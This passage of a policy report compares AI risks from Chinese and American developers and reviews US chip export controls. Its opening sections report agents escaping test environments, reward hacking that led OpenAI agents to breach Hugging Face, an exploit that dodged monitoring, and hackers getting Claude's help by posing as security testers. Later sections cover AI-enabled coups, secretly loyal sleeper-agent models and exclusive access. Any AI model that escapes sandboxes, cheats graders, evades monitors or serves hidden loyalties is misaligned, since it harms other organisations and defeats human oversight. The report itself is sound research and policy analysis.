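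In August the American security company Frontier Security said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government testing environment (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). K3 did not break into any outside company. The researchers said the environment was misconfigured (StartupCafe, *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*), so the escape resembles Anthropic's cases more than OpenAI's.

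In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, looked for further cases in Chinese developers' technical papers. Colville found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers disclosed an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed anyone else's systems.

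This could mean that no Chinese agent has done so, or that developers did not notice a breach or chose not to publish it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese developers had at least one comparable breach in 2026, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard of it if they had (both figures are invented). Hearing nothing should lower the 50% only to about 44%. If the chance of hearing were 80%, hearing nothing should lower it to about 17%.

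The number of runs also matters. Anthropic found three separate incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in every 47,000. At the same rate, a developer that had made only 10,000 such runs would have about an 81% chance of no incidents. Less capable agents would also break into fewer places even if they were just as willing to try, and K3 is weaker at hacking than the best American models.

Incident counts are also a poor way to compare American companies with each other. StartupCafe cites a website's tally from early August that listed seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta. This doesn't show that Meta is safer, because Anthropic found its cases by going through its old transcripts, and a company that never looked would have a lower count even if it were no safer.

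### A common cause and uneven safeguards

OpenAI's main explanation for the Hugging Face attack is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had learned to keep trying, and the only approach left for these tasks was to cheat.

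Chinese developers have the same problem. Colville cites a June paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of training hard toward an imperfect objective. If the Qwen team is right, developers in both countries should expect agents that cheat, and more capable agents will cheat in more dangerous ways.

To test how much the quality of training matters, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its environment and attacked other organizations' systems. It would also give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. In April, before it knew of any breach, Anthropic had stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged problems in more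 than 10% of the environments.

Safeguards can matter even when the model stays the same. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its agents tried to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold. It also says its existing monitoring, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

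Both companies have an interest in showing they can fix the problem, and the fixes may work less well than they hope. METR and Redwood later found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions at OpenAI from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the exploit, but neither group has verified this. Still, if OpenAI's figure is roughly right, one company's decision about where to apply its safeguards changed the risk more than any national difference seen in the behavior tests.

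Such safeguards use computing power, and OpenAI says it is putting significantly more into monitoring. A Chinese developer short of chips might cut monitoring first. Chip denial would then leave it with fewer and weaker agents, but also less supervision of each one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### A Chinese group with an American model

Nobody intended the harm in the agent incidents, but in November 2025 Anthropic reported a deliberate attack. A group that it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which had detected the campaign in mid-September, estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each operation. It said that a small number of the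 break-ins succeeded.

The attackers got Claude's help by pretending to be security testers. Claude's output included some false reports of success, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic closed the accounts and informed the victims it had identified. Some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to confirm its claims, and the main evidence for the link to the Chinese state is Anthropic's own statement.

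If Anthropic is right, the identity of the user mattered a great deal in this attack, and an American developer with comparatively strict safeguards did not prevent it. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but a ban on selling to people in a particular country is hard to enforce against a government's hackers, who are good at disguising their location.

Anthropic's control of the model limited the damage. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, where staff could see what the group was doing and shut it out. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, or the service of a Chinese company that had to cooperate with the state, probably nobody would have stopped it. The group may have chosen Claude because no Chinese model was good enough at the time. If so, an equally good Chinese model would have removed the one safeguard that worked, and so would an equally good American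 open-weight model.

Hugging Face, an American company, had the opposite experience when it investigated the July attack by American models. The safeguards on American models could not distinguish investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face therefore ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to reconstruct about 17,600 logged events. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it had no outside filter, which is also why open-weight models are attractive to spies.

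### What developers publish about safety

American developers publish much more about safety than Chinese ones do. Anthropic says that by 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The SemiAnalysis review of Chinese model releases supports this conclusion.

Colville notes that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests, so a company that publishes nothing may still run them. The figure of 3 in 13 is therefore good evidence of how open the companies are, but weaker evidence of how careful they are. Openness and care are still related, because publishing tests gives others a chance to find mistakes in them.

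The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got grades in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

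The three highest-graded developers are American, but the American average depends on how many companies like xAI and Meta are included. A policy that let every American company buy chips and refused every Chinese one would treat Z.ai and xAI differently, though their grades were about the same. The index also gives credit for disclosure. The institute acknowledged in its summer 2025 edition that Chinese companies less customarily publish safety information and rely more on government regulation than on their own rules.

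Reports by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, give a less bleak picture of China and describe rapid growth in Chinese safety research. In 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, with "red lines" that a model should never cross. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Such commitments are easy to make, however, and Anthropic's count suggests that a year later few of the companies had much public evidence of acting on them.

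Published commitments can be misleading in the United States too. Since May 2025, Anthropic has had filters meant to keep its models from helping with biological weapons. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models, which totaled 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap was probably less dangerous than it sounds, since contractors are not anonymous members of the public. But it was open in December 2025, when Anthropic had the highest score in the index, and graders who worked from published policies could not have known about it. The public found out because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report.

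### Rules on testing and reporting

China has had binding national rules for generative AI services since August 2023. These interim measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and their requirements include a security assessment for services able to influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content and other unlawful output. The measures do not apply to research and development that a company keeps from the public, so they would not have covered internal evaluations like the ones in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out.

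The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state agency within 15 days, but the reports aren't public. The law defines these incidents narrowly, for example as a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. Most of the 2026 breaches hurt nobody and might not have qualified.

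Neither country, then, forced companies to tell the public about such incidents. According to Colville, China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but don't require companies to make them public. A Chinese regulator might therefore know about breaches that the rest of the world doesn't. That could make Chinese developers safer if the regulator acts on what it learns, but it wouldn't help a foreign company making the same mistake.

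Colville gives an example of how the state can reduce openness. Z.ai had kept a public list of security flaws found by its model GLM-5.3, which it said included only already known flaws. It later took the list down and announced that it would publish future findings through state databases. American companies can also withhold information, but legislators, foreign governments and the press have more ways to make them disclose it. Most of what we know about the Medicare delays comes from documents that an Australian senator requested.

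### Reactors and anthrax

Nuclear power and biological weapons research offer a longer record of how political systems handle accidents. The clearest comparison is between two accidents in 1957 at plants that made plutonium for bombs. On September 29 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak in the Soviet Union, and less than two weeks later a reactor caught fire at Windscale in Britain. The Soviet government moved more than 10,000 people away over the following years and did not acknowledge the explosion until 1989. The British government admitted the fire quickly and banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland.

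But Britain kept secrets as well. The physicist William Penney led an inquiry that criticized how the plant was run, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed its full report because he feared it would damage Britain's chances of nuclear cooperation with the United States. People got a prompt warning about the milk because Britain was a democracy, but military and diplomatic interests kept the full report from them until 1988.

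Secrecy did the most harm when it kept operators from learning about earlier failures. In 1975, an accident at Leningrad damaged part of the core of a reactor of the type later used at Chernobyl. Tests at another plant in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this, but nobody properly explained the danger to the operators at Chernobyl, where it contributed to the explosion in April 1986. Soviet authorities announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

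The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States also had a precedent. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned that other operators might make the same mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island made it without having received his warning, which the company had failed to pass on even though no state secrecy prevented it from doing so.

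The United States and the Soviet Union differed more in how they responded to their accidents. Seven months after Three Mile Island, a presidential commission publicly blamed the operator, the manufacturer and the regulator, and the industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants. The Soviet Union gave foreign experts a detailed account of Chernobyl within four months, but mainly blamed the operators. An international advisory group corrected this in 1992, giving much more weight to the reactor's design.

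Biological research shows a similar contrast. After the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service confiscated hospital records. The laboratory was part of a weapons program that broke a treaty the Soviet Union had ratified, so an honest explanation would also have exposed the program. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and American and Russian scientists then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

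The United States has had its own anthrax failure. For about a decade, the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent nearly 200 laboratories anthrax samples that it believed were dead, but some contained live bacteria. A private laboratory noticed in May 2015, and the Pentagon announced the problem within days. Nobody fell ill, partly because the mistake put far less anthrax into the air than the Soviet one did. Openness shortened the aftermath, but it hadn't prevented the shipments from going on for ten years.

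We can't tell from these cases which system has more accidents. Suppose the two countries had run equally many reactors for equally long, and each had suffered one meltdown. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their accident rates would run from about 1/78 to 78, so either country's true rate could plausibly be dozens of times the other's. The real comparison is even weaker, because the reactors had different designs and historians mostly remember the accidents that went badly.

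The cases are better evidence about how information spreads, since documents and witnesses show who knew what and when. In July 2026, Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found a three-month-old breach. Operators at Chernobyl never got such a warning from Leningrad. If Chinese developers can't or won't publish reports of comparable incidents, other companies will repeat mistakes they could have avoided, and Chinese companies may repeat each other's.

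Judging by Windscale, the American advantage in openness could shrink. Frontier models are still mostly commercial products, so OpenAI and Anthropic could disclose their breaches without revealing a weapon. A government that treated those models as the key to military dominance would have the same reasons Macmillan had to keep its accidents secret.

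## Political systems and the use of AI to seize power

Of the four types of catastrophe, power concentration depends most clearly on who trains the model, because a ruler who wants AI for repression can order a developer in his own country to supply it. The difference in risk between Chinese and American developers is probably smaller than one would expect from China's lack of competitive elections and independent courts, because American checks on power have weakened and some ways of seizing power with AI would bypass those checks even if they were strong.

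### Rulers and the people they need

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to obey them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that this dependence does much to limit power today. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

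In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or even one person would use AI systems in place of the soldiers, officials and engineers they would otherwise have to persuade. The plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Afterwards, strikes would no longer put pressure on the new ruler because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could discard even the allies who had helped.

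Today's models can't do this. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. If robots that can replace soldiers take much longer, the military routes to a coup are remote, but surveillance and political manipulation need only software.

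The argument applies to both democracies and autocracies. A plotter in the United States would have to overcome working checks on power, while in China the Communist Party already holds power and would use AI mainly to keep it. Because Americans have more political freedom to lose, AI could do more harm in the United States compared with today, even if unchecked rule is more likely in China.

### AI that obeys one leader

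Forethought describes three things that would make a coup easier: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Courts, elections, the press and rival companies would protect against each to different degrees.

In Forethought's military example of open loyalty, a head of state facing a dangerous rival insists that new combat robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but don't decide which comes first. When he gives an illegal order, some robots obey. Deciding this in advance is hard. Present military AI follows instructions, and a human operator is responsible for making sure they are legal. To stop a coup, a robot would have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was lawful, and officers may not trust a machine to make that judgment.

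A government can't replace much of its army in secret, so a democracy would have time to object. Reporters could find the contracts, a legislature could refuse the money, and a court could rule that the law takes priority over the president. But Forethought imagines a popular president who replaces officials with loyal AI despite public resignations and press outcry, while judges give in to pressure. Voters could still remove him, unless he had also automated the bodies that run elections. American checks are much more effective before loyal systems go into service, because afterwards a court needs those same systems to enforce its rulings.

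Competition between companies doesn't help much here, because a company that refuses to build an obedient system may lose the contract to one that agrees. It helps more if the military buys from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, so that no single flaw affects every robot.

In China the army already answers to the party, and no court could change that. The remaining protection is that individual soldiers and officials may refuse an order, and AI would remove that protection. For openly loyal AI, the risk therefore at first depends heavily on which country trains the model, but the difference shrinks if American checks fail to stop deployment.

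### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system would pass its tests and work normally until the person it really served gave an order. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely culprit. That person could have obedient AI workers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on when they helped train their successors, and eventually an army could buy weapons controlled by one of these models.

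Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would currently take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If the job needed 50 people and each had a 5% chance of exposing it (invented numbers), the chance that at least one would do so is about 92%. If AI did most of the work and only three people knew, the chance would fall to about 14%.

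The political system offers much less protection against an AI's secret loyalties than against open ones, because judges and voters can't act on loyalties they don't know about, and newspapers need a source to report them. Auditors might be able to find hidden loyalties with the help of rival companies' models, but they would also need access to the suspect model's training data, and the models they used couldn't be much less capable than the suspect model.

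An American executive might even have more freedom than a Chinese one to try to seize power with AI, because the Chinese Communist Party watches companies closely for rival centers of power, though this is speculative. But an American engineer who discovered the plan could also tell a newspaper or a senator, while a Chinese engineer could safely tell only the party, whose leaders might be behind it.

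### Exclusive access

Even if the army doesn't use AI, someone with far better AI than everyone else could use it to hack military systems, design weapons in secret or plan a political takeover. Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow. Fewer organizations will be able to afford frontier models, and a company that automates its own research may pull ahead of the rest. Inside that company, AI may replace the researchers who now have access to each new model, leaving a few executives or officials with full access.

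Rival companies are the most useful check on using AI to seize power. If several independent developers have similar AI, one can detect or resist what another is planning. The United States has several leading developers. China has several good ones too, but a single party has authority over them all, so they may not act as a check on it.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in 2026 shows what a mild form of exclusive access might look like. The company considered the model too dangerous for public release, mainly because of its hacking skill, and gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software first. This was probably sensible, but a private company decided who could prepare for a new kind of attack, and no court or elected body had set the criteria.

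Open-weight models reduce this risk by spreading capabilities widely. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so denying chips to their developers might leave Americans with fewer alternatives if someone inside a leading American project tried to take power. The protection is only partial because open models trail the frontier, and Forethought warns that a lag of months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research.

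### Amodei's ranking of actors

Amodei ranks the groups he worries about most based on their access to AI, their existing political power and whether they have a history of repression.

| Rank | Actor | Why he worries | What limits the worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already running a high-tech surveillance state | China is behind in AI and in making advanced chips |
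| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few people that leaders could get around the usual safeguards | Laws and norms against turning the army and spies on citizens, though some are eroding |
| 3 | Non-democracies with large data centers | Governments could seize the data centers and use the AI in them | They mostly can't train frontier models themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

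The ranking doesn't show how far apart the actors are. Someone could accept it and think the party is ten times as dangerous as the American government, or only slightly more dangerous. The case for chip denial depends heavily on the size of that difference.

Forethought disagrees with Amodei's placement of AI companies at the bottom of his list. It puts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup, alongside heads of state and military officials. Amodei thinks companies lack the infrastructure of a state, but a company whose models secretly controlled the state's weapons wouldn't need weapons of its own. The two lists also differ in scope, because Amodei includes governments strengthening their existing hold on power, while Forethought is mainly concerned with people taking new power.

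Amodei admits it is awkward for him to rank AI companies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells AI to American defense and intelligence agencies, and both give it a reason to emphasize China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the largest American technology companies promoting the contest with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has used the contest to argue against safety regulation. Amodei wants more regulation, so he isn't just repeating the industry's case, but his ranking needs support from people with less at stake.

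He would limit democracies too, writing that they should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home and should be very careful with autonomous weapons, because a handful of people might command a drone army by themselves. He adds that existing law may not be enough. The US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out what millions of people think of the government.

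### Repression in China

China's government already uses AI against its own people. Amodei cites AI-based surveillance in the repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, and says China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. He thinks a far more complete version of this surveillance may be the default outcome in those countries. Censorship in Chinese models' answers also shows that the state can get private developers to build in its political preferences.

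This is good evidence of intent, but weaker evidence of what frontier models would add, because Amodei doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of police, informers and detention camps. Face recognition, probably the best-known surveillance tool, needs far less computing power than a frontier model, so a government can repress people brutally with mediocre AI.

Better models would mainly let a large state understand what its people say. Suppose 1.4 billion people each speak or write roughly 20,000 words a day, and a model can process a million words for roughly 10 cents. Processing everything would cost $2.8 million a day, or about $1 billion a year. Collecting the recordings would cost more, but the state could afford the processing even if a chip shortage made it ten times as expensive.

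Chinese citizens would have few ways to resist this. They have no independent courts to protect them or newspapers free to campaign for them, and they can't vote the party out. The danger is that AI would also remove the informal limits on the party's power, such as officials who ignore violations or the chance that protests grow too large for a future leader to suppress.

### Checks in the United States

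The comparison also depends on how well American institutions work, and the latest ratings are worse than many supporters of chip denial assume. V-Dem, an international research project, asks experts on each country, usually at least five per question, to rate its political institutions. A statistical model combines their answers into scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The American scores fell sharply in 2025.

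| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Electoral democracy index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Limits on the executive by the legislature | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Limits on the executive by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States had dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries on the liberal democracy index, which measures both elections and limits on government. The report no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. A comparable decline took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. China still ranks far lower, in a bottom group that includes North Korea and Myanmar.

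These are expert judgments with some uncertainty, and V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 liberal democracy score. Four of the project's five principal investigators criticized the annual report for using inflated language and overstating some of its conclusions, such as the extent of the recent decline in democracy worldwide. But they defended the data and called the American decline "the big story" of the year. So the lower score is fairly believable, even if the report's claim that American democracy is being "dismantled" goes too far.

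The largest fall was in Congress's willingness to restrain the president. This matters because Congress would have to question a plan for AI that obeys him personally. The courts declined much less, but their power is also limited. When the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different legal provision.

Scores for elections show little decline so far, but V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores rely on the 2024 vote. The midterm elections in November 2026 will be the next national test. About seven in ten Americans are dissatisfied with the way their democracy works, according to the Pew Research Center.

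Democracies can recover after a government weakens the checks on its own power. Voters replaced such governments in Brazil in 2022 and in Poland in 2023, although Poland's democracy score is still below its 2015 level. This is a large American advantage over China, where voters cannot replace the government. But recovery takes time, and advanced AI could arrive while checks are weak. A president who had loyal AI throughout the government might not allow the next election to go against him. The risk of an AI-enabled coup therefore depends more on the strength of American checks in the few years when the technology arrives than on their average strength over the past century.

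### Would Chinese-led AI be worse?

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online discussion, someone who is neither American nor Chinese asks why AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can) would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party than under the US government. People who want the United States to lead often treat the answer as obvious. The best replies concern institutions, not national character. American voters, judges, reporters and nonprofits might stop someone from using early AGI to concentrate power, and the press would be more likely to reveal reckless behavior. Elections would also let the country change direction if AI upended the economy.

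One participant argues that the Chinese Communist Party might share the wealth from AI more fairly, since American productivity growth has mostly enriched the wealthy for decades. Another replies that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred spending on industry and national strength to spending on consumers. Neither country's current policy is a reliable guide to what it would do with vastly more wealth. But the American political system, as long as it survives, gives people without much money a way to demand a share.

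A secure regime might also become less repressive, because rulers whom nobody can overthrow have less reason to fear criticism. Life under it could be comfortable. But entrenched autocracies have rarely relaxed in this way, and free speech is worth less when it can't change anything. The larger problem is that if a permanent regime made a mistake or got a cruel leader, nobody could correct the mistake or remove the leader.

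*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the Chinese Communist Party is so preoccupied with holding power that it might see a superintelligent AI as a threat and stop it sooner than Washington would. The essay cites Chinese court rulings that protect workers replaced by AI and the country's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips as evidence that China will put other priorities ahead of speed.

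This may be right about misalignment, although refusing the chips could simply mean that Beijing wants to build its own. Officials in an autocracy also tend to hide bad news, as the essay acknowledges, citing Chernobyl. But the same fear of losing power would encourage the party to use any AI it could control to make its rule permanent, so the argument also implies a higher risk of power concentration in China.

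Commenters on the essay point out that an American leader could do the same. Presidents are ambitious too, and one who controlled a superintelligence might use it to stay in office instead of to protect democracy. Another commenter doubts that company chiefs could act as a check, because the government would probably take over their projects first.

These replies show that an American lead isn't safe, but not that it is as dangerous as a Chinese one, because a would-be American autocrat would still have to defeat courts, states and opposition parties that have no Chinese equivalent. The disagreement is mostly about how likely those institutions are to withstand a leader with advanced AI. Nobody has good evidence on that, and V-Dem's ratings are a reason to be less confident in them than a few years ago.

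Policymakers also rarely get to choose between American AI and Chinese AI. One participant in the earlier discussion describes a more realistic choice, between China reaching AGI 3 to 6 months after the United States and reaching it 6 to 12 months after. If both countries will have AGI, the argument that Chinese-led AI would be terrible supports denying chips only to the extent that the added delay changes what happens.

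### When chip controls concentrate power

Controls on computing power can themselves help someone gain too much power. Refusing to export chips is a limited measure, but preventing all evasion, or controlling AI development everywhere, would require a much larger monitoring system. Whoever ran that system could decide which companies and countries got access to a technology that everyone needed.

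Monitoring AI chips would intrude on ordinary users more than monitoring uranium does, though advocates of strict control sometimes compare the two. Inspectors can track uranium without watching everyone who uses electricity, but AI chips are general-purpose, and no known method would identify only their dangerous uses while keeping other users' privacy intact. Requiring cloud companies to identify large customers is far less intrusive than inspecting what every customer does. An inspection system would be more useful to somebody trying to seize power if it had a wider reach or if the courts and legislature supervising it were weaker.

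Chip denial could also strengthen the case for merging American AI companies into one government project, since a single secure project with all the chips may look like the next step toward beating China. Forethought advises against such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because the project would have no domestic rivals and its leaders could get exclusive access to the best AI. In Forethought's worst-case example, the head of such a project makes the army's robots secretly loyal to himself and surrounds the White House with them. A government could, however, deny chips to China while keeping several American companies in competition.

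### Ruling at home and dominating abroad

Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes two fears that people often confuse. One is that China would use AI to overthrow Western governments, which he considers unfounded. The other is that the Chinese government would use AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. He adds that leading in AI might let the United States overthrow the Chinese government, so Beijing could see its own AI as protection.

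Chip denial does relatively little to limit repression inside China. A government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, and models released a year or two earlier may be good enough. Fewer chips would limit the most demanding uses, such as a personalized propaganda agent for every citizen or vast numbers of autonomous drones, and would delay others. That delay would be useful if Chinese politics changed in the meantime. But the surveillance estimate suggests controls would have to be very tight to make mass monitoring unaffordable.

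The risk of world domination depends much more on who is ahead in AI, so chips matter more to it. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with a large lead, because AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that no country is likely to get such a lead, because AI development has no finish line and competitors can copy advances, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might help design its successors.

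An American lead large enough to dominate the world would have to remain under democratic control, because a small group that seized power in Washington could inherit it. Forethought therefore worries about a coup in whichever country is at the frontier of AI, which it says is the United States for now.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive lead and the United States has a 30% chance, and that a small group would then rule the world without checks in 90% of the Chinese cases and 20% of the American ones. The total risk of such rule is 9% + 6% = 15%. If chip denial lowered the chance of a Chinese lead to 4% and raised the chance of an American one to 36%, the total would fall to 3.6% + 7.2% = 10.8%.

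That is a large improvement, but it depends on the 20%. If American institutions were so weak that this figure was 50%, the same policy would reduce the total only from 24% to 21.6%. If the figure started at 20% but chip denial led the United States to merge its AI projects, raising it to 30%, the total after denial would be 14.4%, only slightly below the original 15%.

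## What chip denial by nationality has done so far

Chip denial can lower the chance of a decisive Chinese lead only if it takes computing power away from Chinese companies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but for most of that time Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries, apparently legally. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop these rentals. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, though nobody knows how many, and they haven't stopped Chinese companies from training competitive models.

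### Four years of controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022, to keep China from getting chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernize its military. Those rules applied only to chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China versions with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how BIS closed this gap a year later. BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance density (roughly, computing power per unit of chip area) and required licenses for exports to 43 countries to discourage resale through them.

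The October 2023 rules also introduced the headquarters test, under which exporters could no longer freely send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were for a company that was headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent headquartered there. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses the phrase "wherever located" for such companies. In December 2024, BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

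Since then, policy has gone back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also put export controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 it extended existing blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" six weeks later, after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

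In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its central restriction on chip sales to China. Until then, its default had been to refuse licenses for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review, provided that the American supply is sufficient, the buyer has adequate security procedures, and shipments to China stay below half the American volume. The change did not extend to chips more advanced than the H200. "Denial" therefore means here a licensing system whose strictness has varied with the administration and its trade negotiations.

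### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the new rule should ensure that companies can't get around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

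According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule restricts three ways that Chinese companies unable to buy advanced chips could still get that computing power. They could rent chips in a foreign data center, have chips diverted through another country, or design their own and have a foreign factory make them.

The main change concerns renting chips. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know that the data center gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

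A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 (about 2 × 495 × 16). A data center can therefore give Chinese companies access to up to 757 H100s without triggering the requirement. With Nvidia's newer B300, the limit is 222.

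This is very little computing power for a frontier developer. At 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which a model counts as a frontier model under California's law. But they could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was impressive two years ago, in about five months. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024, on chips with roughly the H100's processing speed.

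A Chinese company may also be able to rent from several data centers at once, because the limit applies to each data center or group of linked data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate. Scattered clusters are poorly suited to a single large training run but work well for running finished models for users.

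Chip sellers must collect information about how a data center checks its own customers, including who owns them. If the data center won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. The rule also covers indirect use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that a data center's direct customer may itself be training or providing models for a Chinese company. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

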